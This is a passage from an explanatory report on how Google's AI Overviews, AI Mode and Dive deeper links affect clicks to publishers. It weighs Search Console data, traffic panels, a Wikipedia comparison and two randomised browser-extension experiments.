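As a result, Dive deeper can raise or lower the click-through rate. If it gives a second link to a site that the answer already cites, the chart's impressions stay the same and any extra click raises the rate. If it links to a site that the answer doesn't cite, impressions go up and the rate may fall even as visits rise, so clicks are a better measure of traffic than the rate.

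Smaller details can also cause mistakes. Days follow Pacific Time, so in winter a British site's Monday starts at 8 a.m. The table stops at 1,000 rows, and an exported file shows missing values as zeros. For privacy reasons, Google doesn't show owners the exact questions people asked. It offers "query groups" instead, which sort searches into topics.

### The first click figures

When Google announced the click data, it said that 50% of sites that get AI impressions every day have a higher click-through rate from AI features than from Search overall. The figure counts a small blog the same as a national newspaper, and it doesn't show whether sites get more visits than they would without AI answers.

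Early checks by outsiders were less favourable. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports a combined click-through rate from AI features across ten sites that was well below that of web search. *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) reports lower rates from AI features on most of the publisher sites examined. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) describes figures shared by site owners, with rates ranging from worse to better than ordinary search.

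All of this can be true at once. The outside samples are small and not random, and a combined rate depends mostly on the sites with the most impressions. The benchmark is also loose, because a site's overall rate includes listings far down the results page, which few people click. A site with many such listings has a low overall rate that its AI links can easily exceed.

Wilson-Beales also compared two periods and found that AI impressions rose on every site, but the click-through rate fell on most of them. More impressions therefore don't guarantee a matching rise in visits.

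### Why Dive deeper clicks are hard to isolate

When the reports were new, Practical Ecommerce's *Search Console's New AI Data Is a Start* criticized the lack of a filter for the AI feature that produced an impression. Search Engine Journal listed a link's position within the answer among the missing data. The December update added clicks but didn't break them down by type of link. Top Stories can also appear inside an AI Overview, and Wilson-Beales found that the report doesn't show whether a click came from a headline there or from a citation.

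A site owner can get some idea of which links bring a page its AI clicks from screenshots of AI Mode answers. If the page keeps appearing in Dive deeper and never as an inline link, its AI clicks probably come mostly from Dive deeper. But the owner can try only a few questions, and other people may get different answers.

Ordinary analytics software, such as Google Analytics, can't reliably distinguish visits from AI Mode from visits from ordinary search results. When someone follows a link, the browser usually passes on the address of the site they came from. AI Mode and the ordinary results are both on Google's site, so visits from either can appear as Google traffic. Publishers can identify visits from their newsletters by adding a tracking code to the links, but they can't edit the links that Google puts in its answers.

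Analytics software records what visitors do once they arrive, which Search Console doesn't, but the owner can't match the two sets of records visitor by visitor. A magazine can count its clicks from AI features and its new subscribers, but not how many people are in both groups. It therefore can't use its own data to check Google's suggestion that visitors from AI features are more likely to subscribe.

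### A site that left Google's AI answers for 28 days

Before Google released any click data, Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter on search marketing, found an indirect way to estimate AI clicks. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) describes using the Search generative AI control to remove one site from AI Overviews and AI Mode for 28 days. Few other publishers wanted to try this. "Everyone is holding off," Chris Dicker, whose company owns the website Trusted Reviews, said that autumn, as Abu-Fadel reported.

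Shepard's site had been getting 500 to 1,000 AI impressions a day, about 10% of its total impressions in Google Search. They stopped within an hour of the opt-out and returned almost as quickly when Shepard opted back in. During the opt-out, AI Overviews still appeared for the same searches, but without the site.

At the time, Search Console reported only total clicks, so Shepard compared the site's totals with and without the AI links. *Google AI Overviews & AI Mode 0.9% Click-Through Rate* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Shepard used the site's overall click-through rate and impressions, and subtracted the known AI impressions. In effect, the opt-out period gives the click-through rate for ordinary listings, and any clicks beyond that rate in the other weeks are the estimate for AI answers.

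The estimated click-through rate for AI impressions was about 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 1.1%, compared with about 0.4% for the site overall. AI answers accounted for a tenth of the site's impressions and an estimated 21% of its clicks from Google.

That figure is less precise than it looks, and "about a fifth" is a fair reading of it. With Shepard's rounded numbers, the range of 0.7% to 1.1% corresponds to about 17% to 28% of clicks. In an earlier post, Shepard put AI answers at 8% of impressions instead of 10%, which would lower the central estimate to 18%.

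Shepard also found that ordinary listings got about 2.3% more clicks when the site appeared in AI answers too. Shepard calls this a halo effect, in which people who see a site twice on one page may be more likely to trust it. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The published figures imply that the site got only 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google in total, so a 2.3% lift is perhaps 10 to 20 clicks over the four weeks, which could easily be chance. The drop in total clicks was much larger, at roughly 125 to 250, and is harder to attribute to chance.

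Total clicks also can't separate the two effects, because a lost click on an AI link reduces the total by the same amount as a lost click on an ordinary listing. Some readers who no longer see the AI link may use the ordinary listing instead. Search Console now reports AI clicks directly, so an owner who repeats the test can separate the effects better. If it shows 200 AI clicks in the four weeks before an opt-out and the total then falls by only 150, other clicks have probably replaced 50 of them.

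Switching the links off and on again makes the test stronger than a single before-and-after comparison, because a steady decline would not reverse when the links came back. However, the test covered only one site, and Shepard had worked to get links in AI answers, so the site's share of AI clicks may be unusually high. New posts and searches for the site's name also affected its average position in the results during the test.

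The 21% measures how much links in AI answers help a site when Google shows the answers anyway. It doesn't show that the site gained from AI search overall, because the same answers may have taken away more clicks than their links brought in. Measuring the net effect would take an experiment that hides AI answers from randomly chosen users.

### A before-and-after comparison for Dive deeper

Shepard's method can't isolate clicks from Dive deeper, because the control removes every kind of AI link at once. A site owner can instead compare AI clicks before and after the Dive deeper section appeared. The reports include some older click data, since Wilson-Beales could compare two periods on the day of the release.

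Suppose the gardener takes the four weeks from 18 October to 14 November as the "before" period. This period starts after Google announced its October link changes and ends before the first reported sighting of Dive deeper on 21 November. The "after" period is the four weeks from 10 January, which avoids Christmas. Both periods contain whole weeks because people search differently at weekends.

The gardener also needs a comparison group. Once a week, the gardener types the main question behind each page into AI Mode and notes where the page appears. Twenty pages appear in Dive deeper, and another twenty on similar subjects get inline links but never appear there. The numbers below are invented.

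| Pages | AI clicks before | AI clicks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages seen in Dive deeper | 500 | 400 | −20% |
| 20 similar pages not seen there | 600 | 420 | −30% |

The gardener needs the comparison pages to judge whether Dive deeper caused the 100-click drop in the first row, because few people are interested in weeds in January. Clicks to the comparison pages fell by 30%. If clicks to the first group had fallen by the same percentage, it would have had 350. It had 400, so Dive deeper may have added 50.

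It may also have added nothing. With counts this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size, in either direction, about one time in seven. The gardener would need more pages or longer periods to be confident.

A site that reviews products could make the opposite mistake and credit Google's new links for a seasonal rise in clicks. Black Friday came six days after the first reported sighting of the links, so the site's clicks may have jumped in late November anyway. Comparison pages help only if their traffic follows the same seasonal pattern, so a guide to cleaning a television is a poor comparison for a guide to choosing one.

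Ranking updates are harder to deal with. Schwartz (2026) reports in *December 2026 Google Webmaster Report* that Google completed a core update, a broad change to its ranking systems, in November and has announced another for December. If an update lifts both groups equally, the comparison cancels it out. But an update might favour long, detailed guides, which Google might also prefer for Dive deeper. To check for this, the gardener can subtract AI clicks from total web search clicks for each group, which leaves the clicks on ordinary results. If those also rose in the first group but not in the second, the ranking update is a likelier explanation than Dive deeper.

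The comparison group can't correct for a news event that affects just one page. If a government banned a common weedkiller in January, the gardener's page about it could get more clicks than the other 39 pages combined. The gardener should check the clicks page by page, then repeat the calculation, leaving the weedkiller page out of both periods.

A more serious weakness is that Google chooses the pages in Dive deeper. It may pick pages that are already becoming more popular and would have gained clicks anyway. Before trusting the result, the gardener should check that clicks to both groups were following similar trends in the weeks before the section appeared.

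If Dive deeper reaches some countries later than others, a site can also use the report's country figures to compare the same pages in countries that have the section and countries that don't yet. The site would need to know when the section arrived in each country, and Google has not published those dates.

Choosing pages at random would be better still. Abu-Fadel reported that Google is due to offer controls for individual pages by 3 March 2027. These should let an owner withdraw a random half of a site's pages from AI answers and compare the two halves. Like Shepard's test, this would measure the combined value of all AI links, including Dive deeper links.

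## How far Google's traffic to publishers has fallen

Only Google knows how many visits it sends to the web as a whole, so everyone else has to estimate. Chartbeat, an analytics company whose software runs on thousands of news and media sites, counts the visits that reach its customers, so its numbers leave out all other sites. Similarweb and Comscore record the browsing of a panel of people and count what they do after a search. This method can cover every site, but it only includes visits by people on the panel.

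### Visits that reach publishers

Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*. This was the largest annual drop in Chartbeat's figures and twice the previous year's rate of decline. Visits from Google Discover also fell faster than the year before, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*.

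The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting date. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) gives Chartbeat data for more than 2,500 sites, which together lost a third of their Google Search visits in the year to November 2025 but only 21% from May 2023 to November 2025. If both figures are right, visits rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024. The US presidential election was also in November 2024, so a comparison from that month starts at a high point. But the election doesn't explain most of the fall, because Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) starts a month later and still finds a 34% drop by December 2025.

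Small sites lost a much larger share of their search visits than large ones. Chartbeat puts the fall at 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% for those with 10,000 to 100,000, and 22% for larger sites. It is unclear whether these falls took one year or two. Chartbeat's report labels the figures "YoY" (year on year), but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which had the data directly from Chartbeat, says they cover two years. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* gives no period. A 60% fall over two years is about 37% a year, so the figures are safer for comparing small sites with large ones than for working out a yearly rate. They also leave out sites with fewer than 1,000 page views a day.

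Chartbeat also tracks the share of page views that come from search. In North America, this share fell from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12% a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). It also fell from 19% to 13% in Northern Europe and from 53% to 33% in Central Asia. The share rose in only one of the ten regions, Africa, from 41% to 46%. Chartbeat says total traffic in its network held steady, so most of the change should reflect lost search visits, not just growth in other sources.

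Chartbeat and Similarweb both recorded declines in total traffic to publishers, but neither total isolates traffic from Google. Chartbeat counted about 6% fewer page views a week in 2025 than in 2024, which it considers normal after a year full of elections. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites Similarweb data in which visits to top American news sites fell 30%, from a peak of about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Chartbeat's total covers the world and counts every page a reader opens, while Similarweb's counts visits in one country and starts from the election peak.

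### Searches that end without a click

In the first four months of 2026, 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click, according to SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026), which uses Similarweb's panel. The other 32% includes clicks on advertisements and on Google's own services, such as YouTube and Maps, so the share of searches that led to no publicly available website is higher than 68%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* incorrectly gives 68% as that share.

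For every 1,000 Google searches, 232 clicks went to the open web, meaning unpaid links to sites that Google doesn't own, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows*.

SparkToro's figure for 2024 was 360 clicks per 1,000 searches, but it came from a different company's panel, which may explain some of the drop. Both datasets are also incomplete. The 2026 data cover searches in a browser and leave out Google's mobile app, where SparkToro expects even fewer clicks.

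Many zero-click searches lead to another search. The share of these searches grew by 7.2 percentage points between the two studies, to 29%, while the total zero-click share grew by about 7.5 points. Most of the increase therefore came from people who searched again, and some of them may have clicked later.

SparkToro sells audience research software, and its co-founder Rand Fishkin is publishing a book on marketing without clicks. Fishkin attributes the rise mainly to AI Overviews and not to AI Mode, which accounted for only 0.34% of the searches. Almost all of publishers' losses up to the spring of 2026 therefore happened outside AI Mode, where the Dive deeper links now appear.

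### Other explanations for the fall

Business Insider's visits from search fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, UCLA Anderson Review reports, and it cut 21% of its staff. But Google didn't launch AI Overviews in the United States until May 2024, two years into that period. The magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith got about 60% of its traffic from Google in 2021 and later only about a third. Growth in its other traffic could account for part of that drop in share.

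Changes in Google's rankings could also explain the fall in traffic. Google regularly changes how it orders results, and a site that drops from second place to ninth loses visits even if no AI answer appears. If a competitor gains those visits, total traffic to publishers doesn't change. But Chartbeat's customers could lose visits as a group if Google began to favour forums or shops.

Chartbeat counts visits from Google's Discover feed as search traffic, although users don't type queries there. In August 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reported that search's share of traffic to 565 American and British news sites had been stable for years. That share included Discover, so growth in the feed could have hidden a fall in visits from actual searches. Discover traffic also fell, by 16% in the year to December 2025. AI Overviews can't be the direct cause, because they appear on results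 pages and not in the feed.

People's habits have changed too. SparkToro points to people using YouTube, Instagram and TikTok instead of search engines. In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues that publishers were already losing the readers who came to them directly or searched for them by name, and that AI is not the root cause. If people stop searching for a newspaper by name, its Google traffic falls no matter how Google presents the results.

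The marketing agency Seer Interactive found that even for searches without an AI Overview, the click-through rate on unpaid results fell 41% in a year, according to UCLA Anderson Review, which calls the cause unclear. Something other than AI Overviews must have reduced those clicks, unless AI answers have made people less inclined to click even when none appears.

Search's share of North American page views was still 21% in the third quarter of 2025, more than a year after AI Overviews launched, and then fell to 16% and 13% in the next two quarters. The delay doesn't rule out AI Overviews as a cause, because Google was expanding them during that time. Semrush, which makes search marketing software, found that searches for a particular website made up 0.84% of those that triggered an overview in January 2025 and 10.33% by October.

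### People who ask a chatbot instead

People now take some questions to chatbots instead of Google. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Nicolas Padilla and colleagues of 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023, before AI Overviews existed. Their searches held steady for about five months, then fell by 21.7%, most sharply for questions beginning with words like "how" or "why". Their traffic to the web's smallest sites fell by 41.8%, while the top 500 sites saw no significant decline. Heavier losses among small publishers therefore don't show that AI Overviews in particular are to blame.

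In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied what happened when ChatGPT began to search the web, using Comscore's records of American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a ChatGPT session can contain several questions, and many sessions involve writing or coding, where users don't expect links. Still, publishers whose readers switch to ChatGPT will probably get few of them back through its links. Sites funded by advertising also got a much smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's.

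It is harder to establish whether ChatGPT reduces searching. Households that began to use it regularly searched more for the first four weeks, then less, and after 20 to 30 weeks they made about 39% fewer searches than before. But people choose when to start using ChatGPT, so something else may have caused the drop. For example, someone looking for a job might take up ChatGPT and search Google heavily at the same time, then cut back on Google once they find work.

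Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing users didn't choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without logging in with 429 that had used Google's Gemini chatbot but not ChatGPT. ChatGPT use rose, but searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo didn't detectably change overall. The margin of error includes a rise or fall of nearly four searches a week.

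Light-searching households cut back by 3.7 searches a week, or 36%. They had made only about ten a week, so even this large percentage cut took few searches from Google.

A rough calculation suggests that ChatGPT was too small at the time to explain losses of a third or more. In the busiest month, about 8% of the panel's households used ChatGPT and 49% used Google. If all the ChatGPT households also used Google, searched as much as everyone else and then cut their searches by 39%, Google would have lost about 6% of its searches. The effect may be larger now. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 statement that ChatGPT handles a fifth as many searches as Google.

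### What happened to Wikipedia

To isolate the effect of AI Overviews, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared traffic to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with traffic to their German versions, and a similar number with their French ones. About 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States, where AI Overviews became standard in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions live in European countries where Google didn't introduce them by default until 2025, so those editions give a good approximation of what would have happened to the English articles without AI Overviews.

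The table gives the average number of monthly visits per article from search engines.

| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to the English articles fell by almost 16% after AI Overviews appeared. Visits to the German articles, which had no AI Overviews, also fell by nearly 11%, perhaps because people look things up less in summer. If visits to the English articles had fallen by the same proportion, they would have had about 3,764 visits each. They had 3,559, which is 5.45% fewer, and this gap is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. Using the French articles for comparison instead gives an estimate of 4.82%.

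The gardener used the same method, called difference-in-differences, for Dive deeper. It can't remove the effect of a change that mainly affected English speakers. If Americans took up chatbots faster than Germans did in 2024, some of the gap would be due to ChatGPT.

To check whether the editions were already drifting apart, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested a false launch date of March 2024 for AI Overviews and found no significant effect. They also calculated that the result holds if later changes in the gap between the English and German editions stay within 40% of the largest change before the launch, or within 35% for the gap between English and French. That margin is fairly narrow, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A shorter comparison with Japanese articles showed a fall of 16.5%, but the researchers treat it only as support for the direction, because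 the Japanese edition has a very different audience.

An effect of about 5% is small next to the losses in Chartbeat's data, but it is an average that includes many visits AI Overviews couldn't have affected. These include visits from readers in countries without overviews, from people who used other search engines, and from searches for which Google showed no overview. If the whole effect came from American readers, their visits fell by about 13%. The data also stop in 2024, before Google showed overviews for more kinds of search.

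Wikipedia is also one of the sites that AI answers cite most often, but any visits from those links were too few to make up for the ones it lost. That is a discouraging precedent for publishers who hope Dive deeper will restore their traffic, although the links in 2024 were less prominent.

### Google's case that clicks are steady

Google disputes that it is sending fewer visits. In August 2025 Liz Reid, its head of search, wrote that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" and that reports of a decline were based on "flawed methodologies", according to UCLA Anderson Review. Reid has also said that AI Overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page, finds a fact and leaves. If so, the remaining visits would be worth more on average.

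Search Engine Journal notes that Google has published no data to support either claim. The click figure that Google released in December 2026 compares click-through rates within individual sites and gives no totals, so it doesn't help to test them. Reid's statement dates from August 2025, when Chartbeat's figures for search's share of traffic still looked stable. The steep fall in North America came over the following months.

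SparkToro measured clicks per search, while Reid was talking about total clicks, so both could be right if people are searching more. Searches would have to grow by 55% to offset a drop from 360 to 232 clicks per 1,000 searches. That is a lot of growth for two years, though the exact figure is unreliable because the panel changed.

Google's claim that its clicks are stable and publishers' reports of steep losses could also both be partly right if clicks moved from one kind of site to another. Suppose Google sends 400 clicks to news sites and magazines and 600 to shops, forums and official sites. If the first group loses 40%, or 160 clicks, and the second gains 160, the total is still 1,000.

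There is some evidence of such a shift. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues, who found that Reddit communities attracted more comments and more commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. AI Overviews often link to Reddit, which seldom tops the ordinary results, so it had less search traffic to lose than Wikipedia. But more comments don't prove more visits from Google, and one forum's gain doesn't show that Google's total traffic to websites held steady. Google could settle the question by publishing how many clicks it sends to each type of site each year.

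Chartbeat's data weakly support Reid's point about bounce clicks. Internal page views, in which a reader arrives from another page on the same site, rose from about 38% of the total in 2024 to 41% in late 2025. Based on Chartbeat's weekly totals, that is roughly 2.9 billion internal page views a week in both periods. Either the lost search visitors rarely opened a second page, or other readers made up for them. Randomised experiments can test the quality of visits more directly. Even if Reid is right, a site that depends on advertising loses money when bounce clicks stop.

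## Experiments on AI answers and clicks

Traffic records can't fully separate the effect of AI answers from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as chatbots, elections and Google's rankings. Randomised experiments can do this by assigning people to groups by chance, showing AI answers to only some groups, and comparing how often each group clicks. A ranking update or a new chatbot reaches every group alike, so it can't explain a difference between them. Two academic teams published such experiments on Google Search in 2026.

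### How a browser extension changes Google's page

People outside Google can use a browser extension, a small program added to a browser such as Chrome, to change Google's pages after they reach a user's computer. Ad blockers work this way. Researchers used this method on Google before AI answers existed. *Out of Site* (2019) describes an extension that silently removed Wikipedia links from the search results, which in many cases made the results much worse. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to experiments with extensions, points out that such experiments don't need the platform's direct involvement.

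Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, describe an extension they built for Chrome on desktop computers. Each search went through four steps:

1. Google sent its usual results page.
2. The extension checked the page for an AI Overview and recorded its position.
3. If the participant was in the "hide" group, the extension removed the overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. In the control group, it left the page alone.
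4. The extension recorded what the participant clicked and how far they scrolled.

The extension looked for overviews in both groups, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches in the hide group that would have shown an overview with searches in the control group that did. Simply comparing searches with and without overviews would be misleading, because Google decides which searches get one. If it favours quick factual questions, those searches might lead to few clicks even without an overview.

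Searches that didn't trigger an overview served as a check. The extension changed nothing on those pages, and the two groups clicked about equally often.

Pages loaded almost as quickly in the hide group (2.02 seconds on average) as in the control group (1.97 seconds), PPC Land reports. More than 95% of users in each group later said they had noticed nothing different or weren't sure. People are therefore unlikely to have clicked more or less because they had guessed what the researchers were testing.

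Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show regular activity. Of the 3,710 people who started the first survey, 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers also excluded 19 people who worked on Google's programme for rating search results. In their registered plan, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, they had aimed for about 1,500 participants, so the results are less precise than intended.

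The study randomly assigned 396 people to the control group, 374 to the hide group and 295 to a third group, whose searches the extension sent to AI Mode. Each person took part for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

### Clicks with and without AI Overviews

About 41% of searches triggered an overview. For every 100 of these searches, the control group made 37 clicks on unpaid links to outside websites, and the hide group made 62. In their June revision, Agarwal and Sen estimate that overviews reduced these clicks by 39.8%, up from 38% in their first draft in April.

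Overviews also raised the share of zero-click searches from 54% to 73%, an increase of about a third. The study uses a slightly unusual definition of "zero-click" that includes searches in which the user clicked only on an advertisement or another part of Google.

The 39.8% is a net figure, because clicks on links inside the overview also count as outside clicks. Shepard's test on a single site couldn't make this comparison. In an article about their study, Agarwal and Sen say that links inside overviews brought only about 8% of all clicks. Per 100 searches with an overview, that is roughly 3 clicks if the 8% refers to those searches alone, or 10 if it refers to all searches. Either way, sites received 25 fewer clicks in total.

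The average over all searches is more useful for judging publishers' losses. In the April draft, the control group made 52 outside clicks per 100 searches and the hide group made 64, so overviews reduced clicks to websites by about 19%. That is somewhat more than the roughly 13% that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's Wikipedia data imply for American readers in 2024, but much less than the 40% drop in Google referrals that Chartbeat recorded in the year to July 2026. Overviews were already common when that year began. Chartbeat's customers may depend more than other sites on searches that trigger overviews, but overviews probably explain only part of their losses.

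Hiding the overviews sent many more people to websites but didn't measurably change clicks on advertisements, which were about 2 per 100 searches in both groups. With so few ad clicks, the study could have missed a small effect.

Any extra searching that overviews encouraged didn't make up for the lost clicks. Over the two weeks, searches that triggered an overview led to about 16 outside clicks per person in the control group and between 23 and 24 in the hide group. The hide group made about 5 fewer searches per person than the control group, which averaged 98. The margin of error runs from about 22 fewer to 12 more, so overviews may well encourage some extra searching.

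Almost all of the loss came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 87% of them. Hiding these overviews raised clicks to outside sites from 32 to 60 per 100 searches, while hiding overviews further down raised them only from 68 to 69. Google chose the positions, so this doesn't prove that moving an overview down the page would save the clicks. People clicked twice as often when the overview was lower, which suggests that they were doing different kinds of searches.

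The first ordinary result lost the most clicks when an overview appeared above it, falling from 23 per 100 searches to 12. The second result fell from 9 to 4 and the third from 5 to 2.

Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 26 per 100 informational searches, which made up 71% of the searches studied. The study found no clear effect when people were looking for a particular website or wanted to buy or do something, but it had fewer of these searches. The effect was larger among people over 37 and those who felt comfortable with AI tools, and about the same for men and women.

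The experiment's result is closer to the lower end of earlier estimates, although PPC Land describes it as near the upper end. Ahrefs, which makes search marketing software, estimated in April 2025 that overviews cut clicks to top-ranking pages by 34.5%, and raised this to 58% in February 2026. Seer Interactive found a 61% fall in the click-through rate on searches with overviews between June 2024 and September 2025. Comparisons over time can overstate the effect of overviews by including losses that would have happened anyway, and Seer saw a large drop even on searches without overviews.

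### Google's case that fewer clicks do no harm

Google's main arguments predate both experiments. In a Pew Research Center study, people clicked about half as often when an AI summary appeared. Google rejected the study in 2025 for its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports. That objection applies much less to Agarwal and Sen's experiment, because participants chose their own searches while browsing normally and were randomly assigned to see the overviews or not.

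Agarwal and Sen's June revision also tests Liz Reid's claim that overviews mostly remove "bounce clicks". It uses three measures of what people did after they clicked:

- whether they used the back button to return to the search results;
- whether they left within ten seconds without doing anything else on the page;
- how long they spent on the page.

None of the three measures differed meaningfully between the groups. If overviews removed only worthless visits, the hide group should have had many more of them. Suppose 20% of the control group's 37 visits end within ten seconds. If the hide group's 25 additional visits all ended that quickly, its overall rate would be 52%, and the difference would be easy to detect. If only 30% of the additional visits did, the rate would be 24%, and the difference would be much harder to detect.

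The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that publishers lose only worthless visits, but the lost visits could still be slightly worse than average. Time on a page is also hard to record accurately, and none of the three measures tracks whether a visitor subscribed or bought anything.

A better argument for Google is that users lose nothing when they skip a click they didn't need, even if the publisher loses a visit. If someone only wanted to know which month to treat their lawn, an overview that includes the answer saves them the time of opening a gardener's page. Researchers call it *good abandonment* when people leave the results without clicking because they already have what they need. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) warns that neither a click nor the lack of one reliably shows that a search succeeded. Someone might click because the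 results page didn't help, or leave because they had given up.

Agarwal and Sen's final survey gives some idea of whether overviews made searching better. Participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, each from 1 to 5. The averages were around 4 in both groups, with no measurable difference.

This makes a large benefit unlikely, since two weeks without a very useful feature should have made Google seem worse. A small benefit is still possible. Most people in the hide group didn't notice that anything was missing, and an overall rating after two weeks may not reflect a few seconds saved on some searches. Ratings also don't measure whether people got a correct answer. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, therefore goes too far in telling regulators that overviews "give users nothing".

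### The participants who had to use AI Mode

People in Agarwal and Sen's third group made 36 outside clicks per 100 searches, about a third fewer than the control group's 53. The researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, which probably makes the difference look smaller than it was, because each question in a conversation had a chance to produce a click.

The bigger problem is that many people in this group dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension. Others added a different one that puts "udm=14" into each Google search, which brings back a plain list of web links. The researchers counted a person as having left the study at the first such search. Dropout was much lower in the other two groups, and about the same in both.

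Uneven dropout undoes the benefit of random assignment. Suppose half of a group of 100 people make 60 clicks per 100 searches and the other half make 40, for an average of 50. If 30 of the frequent clickers quit because they miss the list of links, the average for the remaining 70 falls to about 46, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Dropout of this kind could explain some of the drop from 53 to 36. Agarwal and Sen therefore call their AI Mode results exploratory rather than a measured effect.

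Participants who stayed in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group did, the quality of information 1.15 points lower, and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. The ratings would probably have been even lower if everyone had stayed, because the people who disliked AI Mode most were the most likely to have left before the survey.

### A second experiment

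Wang, Gleason, Bart and colleagues published the second experiment in August 2026. Lazuk (2026) summarises it for search marketers in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience"*. The researchers registered their plan in advance and studied 1,100 people who used Google in their everyday browsing. They removed both AI Overviews and AI Mode for some participants and limited others to AI Mode. The AI Mode period lasted a week, according to *Studie* (Dobler, 2026), an article on a German website about web design.

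Wang and colleagues measured the click-through rate as the share of searches that led to a click on an outside website. Removing the AI features raised this rate by 8.8 percentage points, and using only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. The relative changes are larger. For example, about 40% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's control group led to an outside click, and a fall of 18.8 points would cut that rate roughly in half, to about 21%.

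News sites, Wikipedia and Reddit all got fewer clicks from people who used only AI Mode. Reddit's communities had become busier after exposure to AI Overviews, so even a site that gains from overviews may lose visits when people move to AI Mode.

People in AI Mode spent more time on each search session but had fewer sessions. They didn't make more searches per session or phrase more of them as questions. The extra time seems to have gone into Google's own pages. People might be expected to explore more if Google is right that its AI features add to ordinary search instead of replacing visits to websites.

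AI Mode also made people trust the information they found less, feel less satisfied and consider Google less useful. They felt less in control of how they searched, judged sources and reached the information they wanted. Some complained that AI Mode showed too few sources or too little variety, and others that it was hard to get to a particular website. These complaints are consistent with the fall in clicks.

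Use of rival search engines (Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo) rose by 11.2 percentage points. This is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction than a survey answer, because people had to make the effort to search elsewhere. Websites may also have recovered some of their lost Google visits through these engines.

The table compares the two experiments. The click figures for Agarwal and Sen come from their April draft, which reports the share of all searches that led to an outside click.

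| | Agarwal and Sen | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,065 | 1,100 |
| Time in AI Mode | Two weeks | One week |
| AI features removed | AI Overviews | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Searches with an outside click after removal | Up 10 points, from 40% to 50% | Up 8.8 points |
| Searches with an outside click in AI Mode | Down 10 points, from 40% to 30% | Down 18.8 points |
| Opinions of AI Mode | Lower satisfaction, quality and ease | Lower trust, satisfaction, usefulness and control |
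| Ways of avoiding AI Mode | Uninstalling the extension or forcing plain web results | More use of rival search engines |

Experiments by different researchers, with different participants, produced very similar results when Google's AI features were removed, which makes those results more credible. The experiments also found that AI Mode reduces clicks, but by different amounts. Agarwal and Sen may have found a smaller drop because they counted each conversation as one search, or because so many people left their AI Mode group. The direction of the effect is more reliable than either estimate of its size.

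### Limits of the experiments

Agarwal and Sen's extension worked only on desktop computers, so their results don't cover phones. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* notes that some mobile browsers offer only limited support for extensions, which makes such experiments harder to run there. The loss of clicks could be larger on phones, because an overview takes up more of the screen and pushes the ordinary results further out of sight.

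The participants weren't typical either. People who take paid surveys and let researchers record their browsing may be more comfortable with technology than most. Since overviews had a larger effect on people who were comfortable with AI tools, the study might overstate the average loss. It might also understate the loss if the participants, whose average age was about 38, were younger than Google's users as a whole.

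The experiment hides overviews and puts nothing in their place, so it doesn't recreate Google as it was before AI. Without overviews, Google might put a featured snippet at the top of more pages, and some people would find their answer there and not click. Publishers might therefore regain fewer visits than in the experiment if Google actually dropped the feature.

Forced use is a particular problem for the AI Mode results. Normally, people can use AI Mode to compare lawnmowers and ordinary search to find their bank's website. The participants had to use AI Mode for both, which probably made them click less and like it less than people who choose it. The results are still relevant to ordinary users, because some users now end up in AI Mode accidentally from an overview.

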